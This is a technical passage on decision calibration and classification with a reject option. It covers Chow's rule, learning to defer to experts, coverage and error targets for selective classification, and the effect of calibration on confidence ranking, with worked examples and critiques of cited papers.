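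In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend decision calibration to such users. The model predicts the averages of m functions of the outcome, chosen so that every loss of interest is a weighted sum of these functions. For many families of losses, m has to be very large or even infinite.

They prove that testing decision calibration then takes at least on the order of √m cases if users always take the action with the lowest estimated loss. In their construction, each prediction is one of m values, and the outcome differs from it by a small amount, up or down. The model is calibrated if a fresh coin toss decides the direction each time, but not if the direction is fixed for each value. As with the calibration decision loss, no test can distinguish the two situations until some value occurs twice, which here takes about √m cases.

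Tang and colleagues give a recalibration algorithm for users who respond smoothly, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × estimated loss). The amount of data required grows as 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no longer depends on m. The gain from second-guessing is at most 2ε + (ln K + 1)/β.

The second term comes from smoothing the choice of action. With two actions and losses between 0 and 1, reducing it to 0.05 requires β to be about 34. At that β, a user who estimates the two losses at 0.30 and 0.32 would still take the action with the higher estimate about a third of the time. Halving the term again means doubling β, which raises Tang and colleagues' bound on the data needed for testing sixteenfold, because the bound grows as β⁴. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* gives a stronger guarantee, against any consistent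 swap of one action for another, but its general bounds grow exponentially with the dimension of the outcome.

Some performance measures cannot be expressed as a loss table, even with finitely many classes. For example, the G-mean is the geometric mean of the per-class accuracies, so the value of one more correct answer depends on all the other answers. Narasimhan and colleagues optimise such measures by solving a sequence of problems, each with an ordinary loss table that the plug-in rule can handle. Each table has its own decision boundaries, so the estimated class probabilities have to be accurate near all of them.

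## Abstaining at a stated cost

A classifier can abstain on doubtful cases, as when a screening programme sends a file to a specialist. If abstaining has a stated loss, it is one more action in the loss table, and the earlier bounds on excess risk already cover it. With two classes, however, there are now two decision thresholds instead of one, and the estimates have to be accurate at both.

### Chow's rule

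Let λ be the cost of abstaining, which for now is the same for every case. Abstaining then has a conditional risk of λ whatever the true class. Since the Bayes rule takes the action with the lowest conditional risk, it abstains when

min_a r(a, x) > λ,

where the minimum runs over the other actions, and otherwise takes the best of those. This is Chow's rule. If the two sides are equal, either choice is optimal. The plug-in version compares the lowest estimated risk with λ.

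When every error has a loss of 1, the lowest conditional risk is the probability that the most likely class is wrong. The rule therefore abstains when

max_y η_y(x) < 1 − λ.

With two classes, the rule abstains when η lies between λ and 1 − λ, which is impossible if λ is 0.5 or more. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, point out that λ can also be read as the highest probability of error the user will tolerate when the classifier does not abstain.

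Measures of uncertainty other than the probability of error can rank cases incorrectly for abstention. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) stresses that, under equal losses, the right score is the probability of error, not the entropy of the class probabilities. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 for two classes, and another has 0.60 for one class and 0.10 for each of four others. The first has the higher probability of error (0.45 against 0.40) but the lower entropy (0.69 against 1.23 nats). If the abstention cost λ is 0.42, Chow's rule abstains only on the first case, while any entropy cutoff that abstains on the first also abstains on the second.

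With unequal losses, the probability of error is misleading too. In the screening programme, a rule based on confidence would abstain on group D before group B, because the most likely class has a probability of 0.80 in group D and 0.85 in group B. But the lowest conditional risk is 0.20 in group D and 0.85 in group B.

### The screening programme with a referral

Suppose the programme can refer a file to a specialist, who always settles the case correctly, at a total cost of λ. Sending a person home has an expected loss of Mη and recalling them has an expected loss of F(1 − η). Comparing each with λ gives two thresholds:

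t_L = λ / M and t_U = 1 − λ / F.

The programme should send people home if their probability is below t_L, recall them if it is above t_U and refer them if it is in between. With F = 1, M = 9 and a referral cost of λ = 0.5, the referral region runs from 0.056 to 0.5. The region shrinks as λ rises and disappears at λ = 0.9, which is the expected loss of either recalling someone or sending them home at the old threshold of 0.1.

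The exact probability doesn't matter as long as it is on the right side of both thresholds. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) note that with equal losses and λ = 0.2, it makes no difference whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Likewise, group D's estimate of 0.95 is as good as its true probability of 0.80. The table shows what the model's four estimates (0.05, 0.08, 0.45 and 0.95) lead to at several referral costs.

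| Referral cost | Referral region | Plug-in mistake | Average loss, Bayes rule | Average loss, plug-in rule | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.044 to 0.60 | Refers group A instead of sending it home | 0.280 | 0.390 | 0.110 |
| 0.50 | 0.056 to 0.50 | None | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.067 to 0.40 | Recalls group C instead of referring it | 0.370 | 0.385 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 0.083 to 0.25 | Sends group B home instead of referring it | 0.430 | 0.610 | 0.180 |
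| 0.88 | 0.098 to 0.12 | Sends group B home instead of recalling it | 0.460 | 0.610 | 0.150 |

At a referral cost of 0.5, the error in group B's estimate, which previously caused all the excess risk, causes none. The group's true probability of 0.15 and its estimate of 0.08 are on opposite sides of 0.1, but both are inside the referral region. At a cost of 0.6, the upper threshold falls to 0.4, which is between group C's true probability of 0.30 and its estimate of 0.45. The programme therefore recalls group C at an expected loss of 0.70, although referral would have a loss of 0.60. Group C is 15 percent of the population, so the excess risk is 0.15 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.015.

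Lowering the cost of referral can increase the plug-in rule's average loss. When the cost falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.325 to 0.390, because group A's estimate of 0.05 is now just inside the referral region and the rule unnecessarily sends half the population to the specialist.

Denis and Hebiri (2015), in *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, object that λ is hard to set and that a poor choice makes the option to abstain pointless. In the screening programme, even the Bayes rule refers everyone if λ is below 0.18 and no one if it is above 0.85. Denis and Hebiri prefer to fix the share of cases that the classifier decides. Where referral leads to further tests or delays treatment, though, the resulting expense or harm is the natural starting point for setting λ.

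### Three kinds of mistake

A plug-in rule with a reject option can classify a case when it should abstain, abstain when it should classify, or choose the wrong class. The excess risk of each error is the conditional risk of the action taken minus that of the best action.

| Mistake | Excess risk for the case |
|---|---|
| Takes action 0 instead of abstaining | M (η − t_L) |
| Takes action 1 instead of abstaining | F (t_U − η) |
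| Abstains instead of taking action 0 | M (t_L − η) |
| Abstains instead of taking action 1 | F (η − t_U) |
| Takes the wrong one of the two actions | (F + M) \|η − t*\| |

The last row is the cost of a wrong decision without a reject option. It also equals the cost of crossing both thresholds, since M(η − t_L) + F(η − t_U) = (F + M)(η − t*). The excess risk of the whole rule is therefore a sum of two terms:

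M E[ |η − t_L| · 1{η and η̂ on opposite sides of t_L} ] + F E[ |η − t_U| · 1{η and η̂ on opposite sides of t_U} ].

Each term has the form of the excess-risk identity for a single threshold. In the screening programme, an error at the lower threshold adds nine times as much excess risk as one equally far across the upper threshold. A programme with limited data for checking its estimates should therefore concentrate on the estimates for people it is about to send home. Denis and Hebiri separate the same three mistakes for equal losses when the share of decided cases is fixed.

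A model can choose the wrong class only if its estimation error is larger than the width of the referral region, 1 − λ/F − λ/M. At a referral cost of 0.5 the width is 0.44, so a model whose errors are all smaller than that never sends home someone it should recall or recalls someone it should send home. At a cost of 0.88 the width is only 0.02, so referral offers almost no protection against these mistakes.

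Overconfident estimates are too far from 0.5, and underconfident ones are too close to it. Neither error changes which class looks more likely, so with equal losses, overconfidence can only make the rule decide when it should abstain, and underconfidence can only make it abstain when it should decide.

Both effects appear in the screening programme at a referral cost of 0.5. A model that doubles every true log odds estimates 0.03 for group B, so the programme sends the group home instead of referring it, at an excess risk of 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255. A model that halves every true log odds raises the estimate for group A from 0.02 to 0.125, so the programme refers the group unnecessarily, at an excess risk of 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16.

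With unequal losses, these mistakes depend on the estimated risk of the best decision, and the estimated probability's distance from 0.5 is not a reliable guide to them. For group C, the estimated risk is 0.55 and the true risk is 0.70, so when abstaining costs 0.6 the programme decides when it should abstain. It makes this mistake even though its probability estimate of 0.45 is closer to 0.5 than the true value of 0.30, which looks like underconfidence.

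### Consistency and rates

The earlier argument for a single threshold applies to each of the two terms. If no estimate is off by more than ε, and the margin condition holds at t_L and at t_U with the same constants C and α, the excess risk is at most

(F + M) C ε^(1+α).

This is the bound for a rule that can't abstain, except that the condition now applies at t_L and t_U instead of at t*. Cases near those two thresholds now matter, while cases near t* no longer do if the referral cost is low enough to keep both thresholds well away from t*.

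Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in *Classification with Reject Option*, established the result for plug-in rules with equal losses. According to Bartlett and Wegkamp's summary, the rate at which the risk approaches its minimum depends on how well η̂ estimates η and on how η behaves near λ and 1 − λ. Herbei and Wegkamp also studied rules that directly minimise the average loss on the training data, including the loss from abstentions. These rules have good theoretical properties, but the minimisation is often too hard to carry out.

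### When the estimates are unreliable

These results describe what happens as the estimates become accurate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, studied inaccurate estimates under equal losses. They observed that if the estimates are too high for one class and too low for another, there may be no single threshold on the highest estimated probability that gives the right reject region.

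Suppose λ is 0.2, so the rule should decide only when the most likely class has a probability above 0.8. Cases that the model assigns to class 1 with an estimate of 0.85 have a true probability of 0.75, while cases that it assigns to class 2 with an estimate of 0.75 have a true probability of 0.85. A single threshold between 0.75 and 0.85 wrongly accepts the class 1 cases and wrongly rejects the class 2 cases. Any other single threshold accepts both sets or rejects both. With a threshold of 0.9 for class 1 and 0.7 for class 2, the rule correctly abstains on the class 1 cases and decides on the class 2 cases.

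Fumera and colleagues choose the thresholds by a step-by-step search, which may miss the best combination. The search starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing. At each step, it tries raising each threshold by various amounts and keeps the change that gains the most accuracy per additional rejection. It stops when none of these changes improves accuracy within the allowed reject rate.

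They tested the method on 10,944 pixels from optical and radar images of farmland in England, with five classes such as carrots, potatoes and bare soil. For reject rates of up to 20 percent, separate thresholds gave a better trade-off between accuracy and rejection than a single one, both for a nearest-neighbour classifier and for a neural network. But they tuned the thresholds on the test data used for the comparison. The search includes the case where all thresholds are equal, so the best set of separate thresholds can't do worse than a single threshold on the data used to choose it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to new images.

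*An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) likewise found Chow's rule unsuitable for two-class problems when the posterior estimates were unreliable. It tested an alternative that takes its thresholds from the classifier's ROC curve, which plots the share of class 1 cases detected against the false alarm rate.

Both methods recalibrate the estimated probabilities only at the thresholds in use, which is enough when λ is known. They do not change the grouping loss.

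Another response is to abstain more often where training cases are scarce. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, note that a network's highest class probability tends to be overconfident far from its training data. They estimate the posterior from nearby training cases, as a weighted average of their classes, and approximate the standard deviation τ̂ of that estimate. With two classes and equal losses, their rule abstains when

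min(η̂, 1 − η̂) + z τ̂ > λ,

where z is a quantile of the normal distribution, 1.64 for a 95 percent confidence level. If λ is 0.2 and η̂ is 0.9, the rule decides when τ̂ is 0.04, because the left side is 0.17, and abstains when τ̂ is 0.08, because it is 0.23. They prove that the rule's risk still approaches the minimum as the data grow, since τ̂ shrinks to zero.

Uncertainty alone does not justify the allowance z τ̂. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so if an estimate is right on average given everything known, acting on it and ignoring its spread minimises expected loss. The allowance can help when estimates are systematically overconfident in regions with little training data. Kotelevskii and colleagues' text experiments fit this explanation. On a sentiment task, their score identified doubtful cases much better than the highest class probability did when the network had very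 little training data, but only slightly better once the network had 1.5 percent of the full training set.

### Learning to abstain without probabilities

Since the rule needs only comparisons with the thresholds, a model could learn those comparisons directly. Bartlett and Wegkamp do this for two classes and equal losses. Their model gives each case a score s, and the training loss depends on z, which is s for class 1 and −s for class 0:

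- 0 if z ≥ 1,
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1,
- 1 − z (1 − λ)/λ if z is negative.

The training loss is the hinge loss with a steeper slope where the score has the wrong sign. At scores of 1, 0 and −1, its expected value is (1 − η)/λ, 1 and η/λ. These are the conditional risks of choosing class 1, abstaining and choosing class 0, each divided by λ, so the score that minimizes the expected loss gives the same decision as Chow's rule. If the classifier abstains on scores between −½ and ½, its excess risk is at most 2λ times the excess training loss. This bound has no square root, unlike the one for log loss.

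Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, extended the analysis to other convex losses. Charoenphakdee and colleagues removed the need for a specially shaped loss by training ordinary cost-sensitive classifiers. With two classes, one classifier is trained to predict whether η is above λ and another whether it is above 1 − λ. The rule chooses a class when both classifiers agree on it and abstains when they place η between the two thresholds. The same construction would work for the screening programme with classifiers for t_L and t_U, because the rule's excess risk is the sum of the two classifiers' excess risks.

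With more than two classes, the method trains one classifier per class to learn whether that class has a probability above 1 − λ. The rule abstains if no classifier accepts the case or if two or more do. Multiple acceptances can happen only through estimation error, because 1 − λ is at least 0.5 and two classes can't both have a probability above 0.5. The classifiers can be trained with any loss that works for ordinary two-class classification, including those, such as the hinge loss, that don't yield probability estimates.

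In Charoenphakdee and colleagues' experiments with several classes and clean labels, a neural network trained with log loss performed almost the same at every abstention cost from 0.1 to 0.4. They attribute this to overconfidence, saying the network failed to abstain on ambiguous cases even after temperature scaling with extra data. This is good evidence against trusting a network's raw probabilities at these thresholds, but weaker evidence against the plug-in rule, since they tried no other recalibration method.

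They also flipped 25 percent of the training labels at random, and a cost-sensitive method with a sigmoid-shaped loss then did best in most settings. With two classes, such noise leaves no posterior above 0.75, so a model that learned the noisy posteriors perfectly would abstain on everything at any abstention cost below 0.25. The comparison is better evidence about tolerance of bad labels than about whether to estimate probabilities.

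In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri instead trained a classifier together with a separate rejector, a function that decides only whether to abstain. The reject region therefore need not follow the contours of the classifier's scores.

Choosing between these methods and the plug-in rule involves the same trade-off as choosing a training loss. A method built around λ may suit a small model better, but it would usually need retraining if the specialist's fee changed.

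### Deferring to an expert

The specialist in the example never made mistakes. In reality, the person or model that takes over a case may also be wrong, more often on some cases than on others, so the cost of abstaining varies. Researchers call this problem learning to defer. If r_E(x) is the expert's expected loss on a case with features x, and κ is the fee for consulting them, then the cost of abstaining is

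λ(x) = r_E(x) + κ,

and the Bayes rule defers when the lowest conditional risk is above λ(x). Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give this version of Chow's rule for a model that is already trained. For equal losses and no fee, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, state it in terms of accuracy: defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the most likely class is.

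Suppose the specialist charges 0.3, misses 5 percent of ill people and wrongly recalls 10 percent of healthy ones. Referring a person with probability η then has an expected loss of

0.3 + 9 × 0.05 η + 0.10 (1 − η) = 0.40 + 0.35η,

and the referral region runs from 0.046 to 0.444. The posterior is still all that the programme needs, because the specialist's error rates depend only on the true class.

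These average rates are not enough if the specialist finds some cases harder than others. Suppose the signs of illness in group B are subtle and the specialist misses 40 percent of its ill members. Referral then has an expected loss of 0.925 per person, so recalling the group, at 0.85, is better. A programme that used the average rates would calculate an expected loss of 0.45 for referral and refer the whole group, even if it knew every probability of illness exactly.

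The plug-in rule for deferral therefore compares two estimated expected losses, and an error in either can reverse the comparison. The excess risk is then at most the sum of the two errors. The model's confidence reflects its own expected loss but not the expert's. With equal losses and a fee of 0.05, deferring lowers the expected loss when the model has a 90 percent chance of being right and the expert has a 99 percent chance, but not when each has a 60 percent chance. Soen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rules based on the model's confidence alone can fail when the expert is a specialist.

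Nalisnick and colleagues examine how accurate the comparison between the model and the human has to be. Deferral doesn't change either one's predictions, so it preserves whatever calibration each has. But the rejector has to be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases on which each is better. Suppose patients with a certain kind of record fall into two equal halves, and a model is right on 80 percent of the patients in each half. A doctor is right on 95 percent of one half and 60 percent of the other, or 77.5 percent on average. A rejector that uses only the averages never defers, so accuracy stays at 80 percent. Deferring the half on which the doctor is better would raise it to 87.5 percent.

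A finer estimate of the doctor's accuracy would capture this gain if a recorded feature distinguishes the two halves. If only the doctor can see the difference, for example from having treated the patient for years, the rejector can't capture the gain with any amount of data. But hidden information is also the best reason to defer, because an expert who sees only x can't be more accurate than the Bayes rule for x, and is useful only where the model falls short of that rule.

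Soen and colleagues train a rejector for a fixed model without estimating the model's and the expert's losses separately. They reweight the population twice, once to favour cases on which the model does well and once to favour cases on which the expert does well. In one version, each case has a weight proportional to exp(−expected loss / γ), where γ sets the strength of the reweighting. The ratio of the two weights depends only on the difference between the two expected losses, so a threshold on this ratio reproduces Chow's rule. The version they use in practice is easier to compute but only approximates the rule. In their experiments, it was competitive with the usual methods and more robust to various kinds of data corruption. Users can also change how often the rejector defers by moving the threshold, without retraining.

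With several experts, the rule picks the class or expert with the lowest expected loss. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) expresses the excess risk of a choice as the accuracy of the best available option minus that of the chosen one, with each expert's consultation cost subtracted from its accuracy. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) bounds this excess risk by the excess training loss for several purpose-built losses. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) uses the same difference in accuracy when the pool of experts changes over time.

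An expert's accuracy is also harder to learn than a class probability, because a deployed system may get the expert's answer only on the cases it defers. If it underestimates the expert's accuracy on some type of case, it stops deferring those cases and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns from feedback that is both selective and delayed, and judges it by the excess loss of its deferrals instead of its calibration error.

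## Abstaining under a coverage or error target

Often nobody can say what an abstention costs. A hospital may know only that its specialist can read 200 of every 1,000 files, or that the average loss on automated decisions must stay below some limit. Franc and colleagues add that the harm from an error and the cost of an abstention may come in different units, such as health and money. In these cases the user can set a target instead of a cost, using two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. There are two natural targets:

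- **An error target** fixes the highest acceptable selective risk and asks for the most coverage.
- **A coverage target** fixes the lowest acceptable coverage and asks for the least selective risk.

### The same rule meets both targets

Franc and colleagues prove that the Bayes classifier with a threshold on conditional risk is optimal under either a coverage target or an error target, as it is when abstaining carries a specified loss. It classifies cases below the threshold and abstains on those above it. If many cases lie exactly at the threshold, it may have to classify a random share of them.

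For a given coverage target, the rule with the lowest selective risk decides the cases with the lowest conditional risk. If a rule decides some cases and abstains on others with lower conditional risk, swapping equal numbers of the two lowers the selective risk and leaves coverage unchanged. Under an error target, the average risk of the decided cases can't exceed the target, so deciding cases with risks below it allows the rule to decide some with risks above it. Coverage is highest when the rule chooses the lowest-risk cases above the target, because they raise the average least.

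The table applies this to the screening programme with its true probabilities. It adds the groups in order of conditional risk.

| Group added | Conditional risk | Coverage so far | Selective risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.180 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.182 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.293 |
| B | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.460 |

If the specialist can read 20 percent of the files, coverage must be at least 0.80. The programme then decides groups A, D and C and a random third of group B, which gives a selective risk of 0.36. If selective risk must instead be at most 0.25, the programme can decide groups A and D and 56 percent of group C, which gives a coverage of 0.63.

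The threshold for that error target is 0.70, much higher than the target. The programme decides some cases with an expected loss of 0.70 because the many low-risk people in group A bring the average down. An error target therefore does not limit the expected loss on any single case. It also does not account for what happens to the cases referred. Meeting a target of 0.25 requires referring all of group B, even if the specialist would do worse on that group than the programme.

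### Why a ranking is enough

A threshold rule needs the conditional risks only to rank the cases. Franc and colleagues call a score a proper uncertainty score if a case with higher conditional risk always gets a higher score. Any such score gives the same optimal rules once its threshold is adjusted. The result also holds for classifiers other than the Bayes classifier, as long as the score ranks cases by the classifier's own conditional risk.

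A risk–coverage curve shows the quality of a ranking by plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Suppose both errors have a loss of 1 and a classifier's cases fall into four equally large groups. The classifier is overconfident and doubles the true log odds of every case.

| Group | True chance of error | Estimated chance of error | Coverage so far | Selective risk so far | Best choice if abstaining costs 0.12 | Plug-in choice |
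|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.05 | Decide | Decide |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Abstain | Decide |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Abstain | Decide |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.308 | 1.00 | 0.21 | Abstain | Abstain |

Halving the estimated log odds would make the model's estimates exact but wouldn't change the order of the groups, so the risk–coverage curve would stay the same. With a coverage target of 0.50, the classifier decides groups 1 and 2 with or without this correction. But with a fixed abstention cost of 0.12, the overconfident model decides three groups where it should decide one, and the average loss, including abstentions, is 0.143 instead of 0.103. Calibration matters with a fixed cost because the rule compares the estimate with that cost, which is set outside the model.

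The same mistake can occur with an error target if the user trusts the model's risk estimates. The screening model estimates the risk of its best action at 0.05 for group D, 0.45 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.72 for B. This order is correct except that A and D are swapped, so at coverages of 0.55 and 0.70 the model achieves the same selective risk as the Bayes rule. But programme staff who relied on the estimates would conclude that they could make decisions for only 10 percent of people within an error target of 0.25, although 63 percent is possible. They need labelled data to find the right threshold.

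Groups A and D swap places even though the model's estimates rank all four groups correctly by probability of illness. With unequal losses, an increasing transformation of the probability of class 1 can reorder the conditional risks, because the risks near 0 and near 1 come from different kinds of error. Platt scaling with a non-zero intercept can also reorder them when losses are equal, since it raises confidence in one class and lowers it in the other. Only an increasing transformation of the risk score itself is certain to leave the curve unchanged.

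### Learning to rank by risk

One score is the conditional risk computed from the estimated posterior. With equal losses, this is 1 minus the highest estimated class probability. Franc and colleagues also give two ways to learn a score for any trained classifier, even if the classifier doesn't output probabilities.

The simpler way to estimate the conditional risk is to train a second model on labelled cases, using squared-error regression to predict the classifier's loss from the features. With unlimited data and a flexible enough second model, the prediction equals the conditional risk.

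The other way aims at the ranking directly. A common summary of a ranking is the area under the risk–coverage curve. To compute it for n cases, sort them from the least to the most uncertain, calculate the average loss on the first i cases for every i, and average the n results. The sorting makes this area hard to minimise, so Franc and colleagues propose the SELE loss (from "selective classifier learning"):

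SELE = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ℓ_i · 1{s_i ≤ s_j},

where ℓ_i is the classifier's loss on case i and s_i is the case's uncertainty score. Each loss counts in proportion to the share of cases with a score at least as high, so a large loss counts least when its case is ranked among the most uncertain. For training, they replace the step 1{s_i ≤ s_j} with the smooth function log(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)). They prove that, over the whole population, minimising either version gives a score that ranks cases by conditional risk.

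They also state that the area is at most twice the SELE loss for any score, which is too strong. Suppose there are four cases and the classifier is wrong only on the one it ranks as most certain. The area is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52, while the SELE loss is 0.25. The factor of two holds if the losses never decrease from the most certain case to the least certain. The proofs about the population don't depend on this bound.

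Traub et al. (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose evaluating with a different area, which they interpret as the average risk of undetected failures. It multiplies the selective risk at each coverage by the coverage before averaging, so a few confident errors count for less. When no two scores are equal, this area equals the unsmoothed SELE loss. In a benchmark with 13 confidence scores, switching to this measure substantially changed the rankings on five of six datasets.

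Franc and colleagues compared scores on 11 classification datasets, using only linear models. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve for logistic regression on five of the datasets, in percentage points of error.

| Dataset | Error at full coverage | Highest class probability | Loss regression | SELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 3.36 | 0.59 | 1.24 | 0.26 |
| Codrna | 4.81 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
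| Letter | 23.32 | 7.43 | 7.44 | 6.42 |
| Covtype | 27.56 | 16.49 | 17.62 | 17.58 |
| Pendigit | 5.29 | 0.69 | 1.97 | 1.55 |

SELE had the smallest area on 9 of the 11 datasets, all except Covtype and Pendigit, and its average rank was significantly better than those of the class probability and loss regression. The learned scores had an advantage because they used a second set of labelled data, which on 9 of the datasets was as large as the classifier's training set. The class probabilities did not use that second set, and refitting or recalibrating them on it might have narrowed the difference.

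The gains were larger for support vector machines, which output no probabilities. Their usual score is the distance from the decision boundary. On Covtype, this distance gave an area of 25.7, hardly better than the error of 27.4 at full coverage, while SELE reduced the area to 17.8. On 11 other tasks with ordered classes, both learned scores beat the distance on every dataset. So a plug-in rule with reasonable probabilities already ranks inputs fairly well, and learning a separate score helps most when the classifier doesn't estimate probabilities.

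### How temperature scaling can reorder cases

Temperature scaling divides a network's raw class scores, called logits, by one positive number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, the highest probability depends only on the size of the difference between the two logits. Dividing by T keeps these differences in the same order across inputs, so the ranking of inputs by highest probability can't change.

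With more classes, the highest probability depends on all the rivals:

highest probability = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−d_j / T)),

where d_j is the distance from the top logit to that of rival class j. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three classes. One case has two rivals at a distance of 1, and the other has rivals at distances of 0.1 and 3.

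| Case | Probabilities at T = 1 | Probabilities at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals at 1 and 1 | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.411, 0.294, 0.294 |
| Rivals at 0.1 and 3 | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.428, 0.414, 0.158 |

At T = 1 the model is more confident about the first case, but at T = 3 it is more confident about the second. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities of the first case's other two classes much closer to that of the top class. In the second case, the second most probable class was already close to the top class, so only the least probable class gains much.

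Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, because any two given cases change places only at isolated temperatures. But this doesn't settle how often swaps happen in practice, because moving from T = 1 to T = 3 reorders every pair that changes places an odd number of times in between, and there may be many such pairs. The formula also doesn't show whether a swap is an improvement, because that depends on the true probabilities.

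### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot compare a classifier with an ideal that decides every case it gets right before any it gets wrong. If the classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, the ideal's accuracy is 1 at any coverage c up to a, and a/c beyond that. The selective classification gap at coverage c is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy on the cases decided.

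Usually, no score based on the features can close this gap. In the four-group example, a is 0.79 and the groups are ranked perfectly by risk. At a coverage of 0.50, the ideal accuracy is 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.90. The gap of 0.10 remains because the features don't fully determine the class.

The area of the gap over all coverages also depends on accuracy. If a score ranks cases at random, the expected area is −a ln a for a model with accuracy a, which is 0.05 at 95 percent accuracy and 0.35 at 50 percent. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports this area for models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one training case. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the area for the highest class probability rose from 0.019 without privacy to 0.205 at the strictest setting. Rabanser presents the area as separating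 the quality of the ranking from accuracy, but the rise overstates how much the ranking deteriorated, because strict privacy also lowers accuracy and so leaves room for a larger gap.

Rabanser and Papernot tested four ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with three sizes of network:

- **The highest class probability** served as the baseline.
- **Temperature scaling** consistently reduced the calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged.
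- **Self-adaptive training**, which relabels uncertain cases during training, slightly improved both.
- **Averaging five separately trained networks** reduced the gap the most.

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of cars. Averaging networks usually raises accuracy too, so better ranking may not explain the whole reduction.

A further experiment by Rabanser and Papernot gives more direct evidence about ranking. They trained a small network to predict another network's errors from that network's internal representation of each image, much as in loss regression. On CIFAR-100, it predicted the errors considerably better than the other network's own confidence did, with or without temperature scaling. It did little better than the confidence of the averaged networks or of the network from self-adaptive training. The internal representation therefore contained information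 about likely errors that the ordinary class probabilities did not reflect, even after temperature scaling.

### A flaw in the bound on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot also bound the gap by a sum of terms, so that a user can see what to improve. Let η_h be the probability that the classifier's chosen class is right. For two classes and unlimited test data, the bound has three terms:

- Bayes noise is the average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the cases decided.
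- Approximation error is the average of |η_h − η| over the same cases.
- Ranking error is the average of η_h over the share c of cases where it is highest, minus its average over the cases decided.

This bound is false in the October 2025 version. Suppose η is 0.1 for every case and the classifier always chooses class 1. Its accuracy is 0.1, so at a coverage of 0.1 the ideal accuracy is 1 and the gap is 0.9. The Bayes noise is 0.1. The approximation error is zero because η_h equals η whenever the classifier chooses class 1, even if that choice is bad. The ranking error is also zero because all cases are alike. The bound is therefore 0.1, a ninth of the gap.

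The approximation term can also be large even when a classifier makes the Bayes decision in every case. Always choosing class 0 is the Bayes decision here, but the approximation error of that classifier is |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. Rabanser's thesis contains the same term and theorem.

The term should measure the shortfall from the Bayes decision, max(η, 1 − η) − η_h. For the classifier that always chooses class 1, the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the bound becomes 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which equals the gap. In general, Bayes noise and this shortfall add up to the error rate on the cases decided, and the gap can't exceed that error rate because the ideal accuracy is at most 1.

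With this correction the bound holds, but it counts bad ranking twice. Suppose a score reverses the order in the four-group example, so that the classifier decides groups 3 and 4 at a coverage of 0.50. The gap is the error rate on those groups, 0.325. The Bayes noise alone equals 0.325, and the ranking error adds another 0.225. Averaging the noise and the shortfall over the cases the classifier would decide under a perfect ranking removes the double counting. The noise is then 0.10, and the total is 0.325. The calibration experiments don't rely on the bound, so its failure doesn't affect them.

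### Does calibration help a classifier abstain?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether calibration helps detect errors. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose, because they often make correct and incorrect predictions harder to tell apart by their confidence. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports the same problem for many popular methods, including some applied during training and some applied afterward.

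According to Rabanser and Papernot, however, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv found in a 2023 study of 523 image classifiers that temperature scaling can slightly improve selective prediction, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error.

Both findings can be right, because "calibration" covers methods with different effects on the ranking. A method that changes the training produces a different network, which may rank the cases differently. Temperature scaling keeps the network but may still reorder some cases, for better or worse. Histogram binning gives many cases the same score, so the classifier has to break the ties at random. Rabanser and Papernot cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which binning and two methods that adjust each class separately consistently lowered the AUROC.

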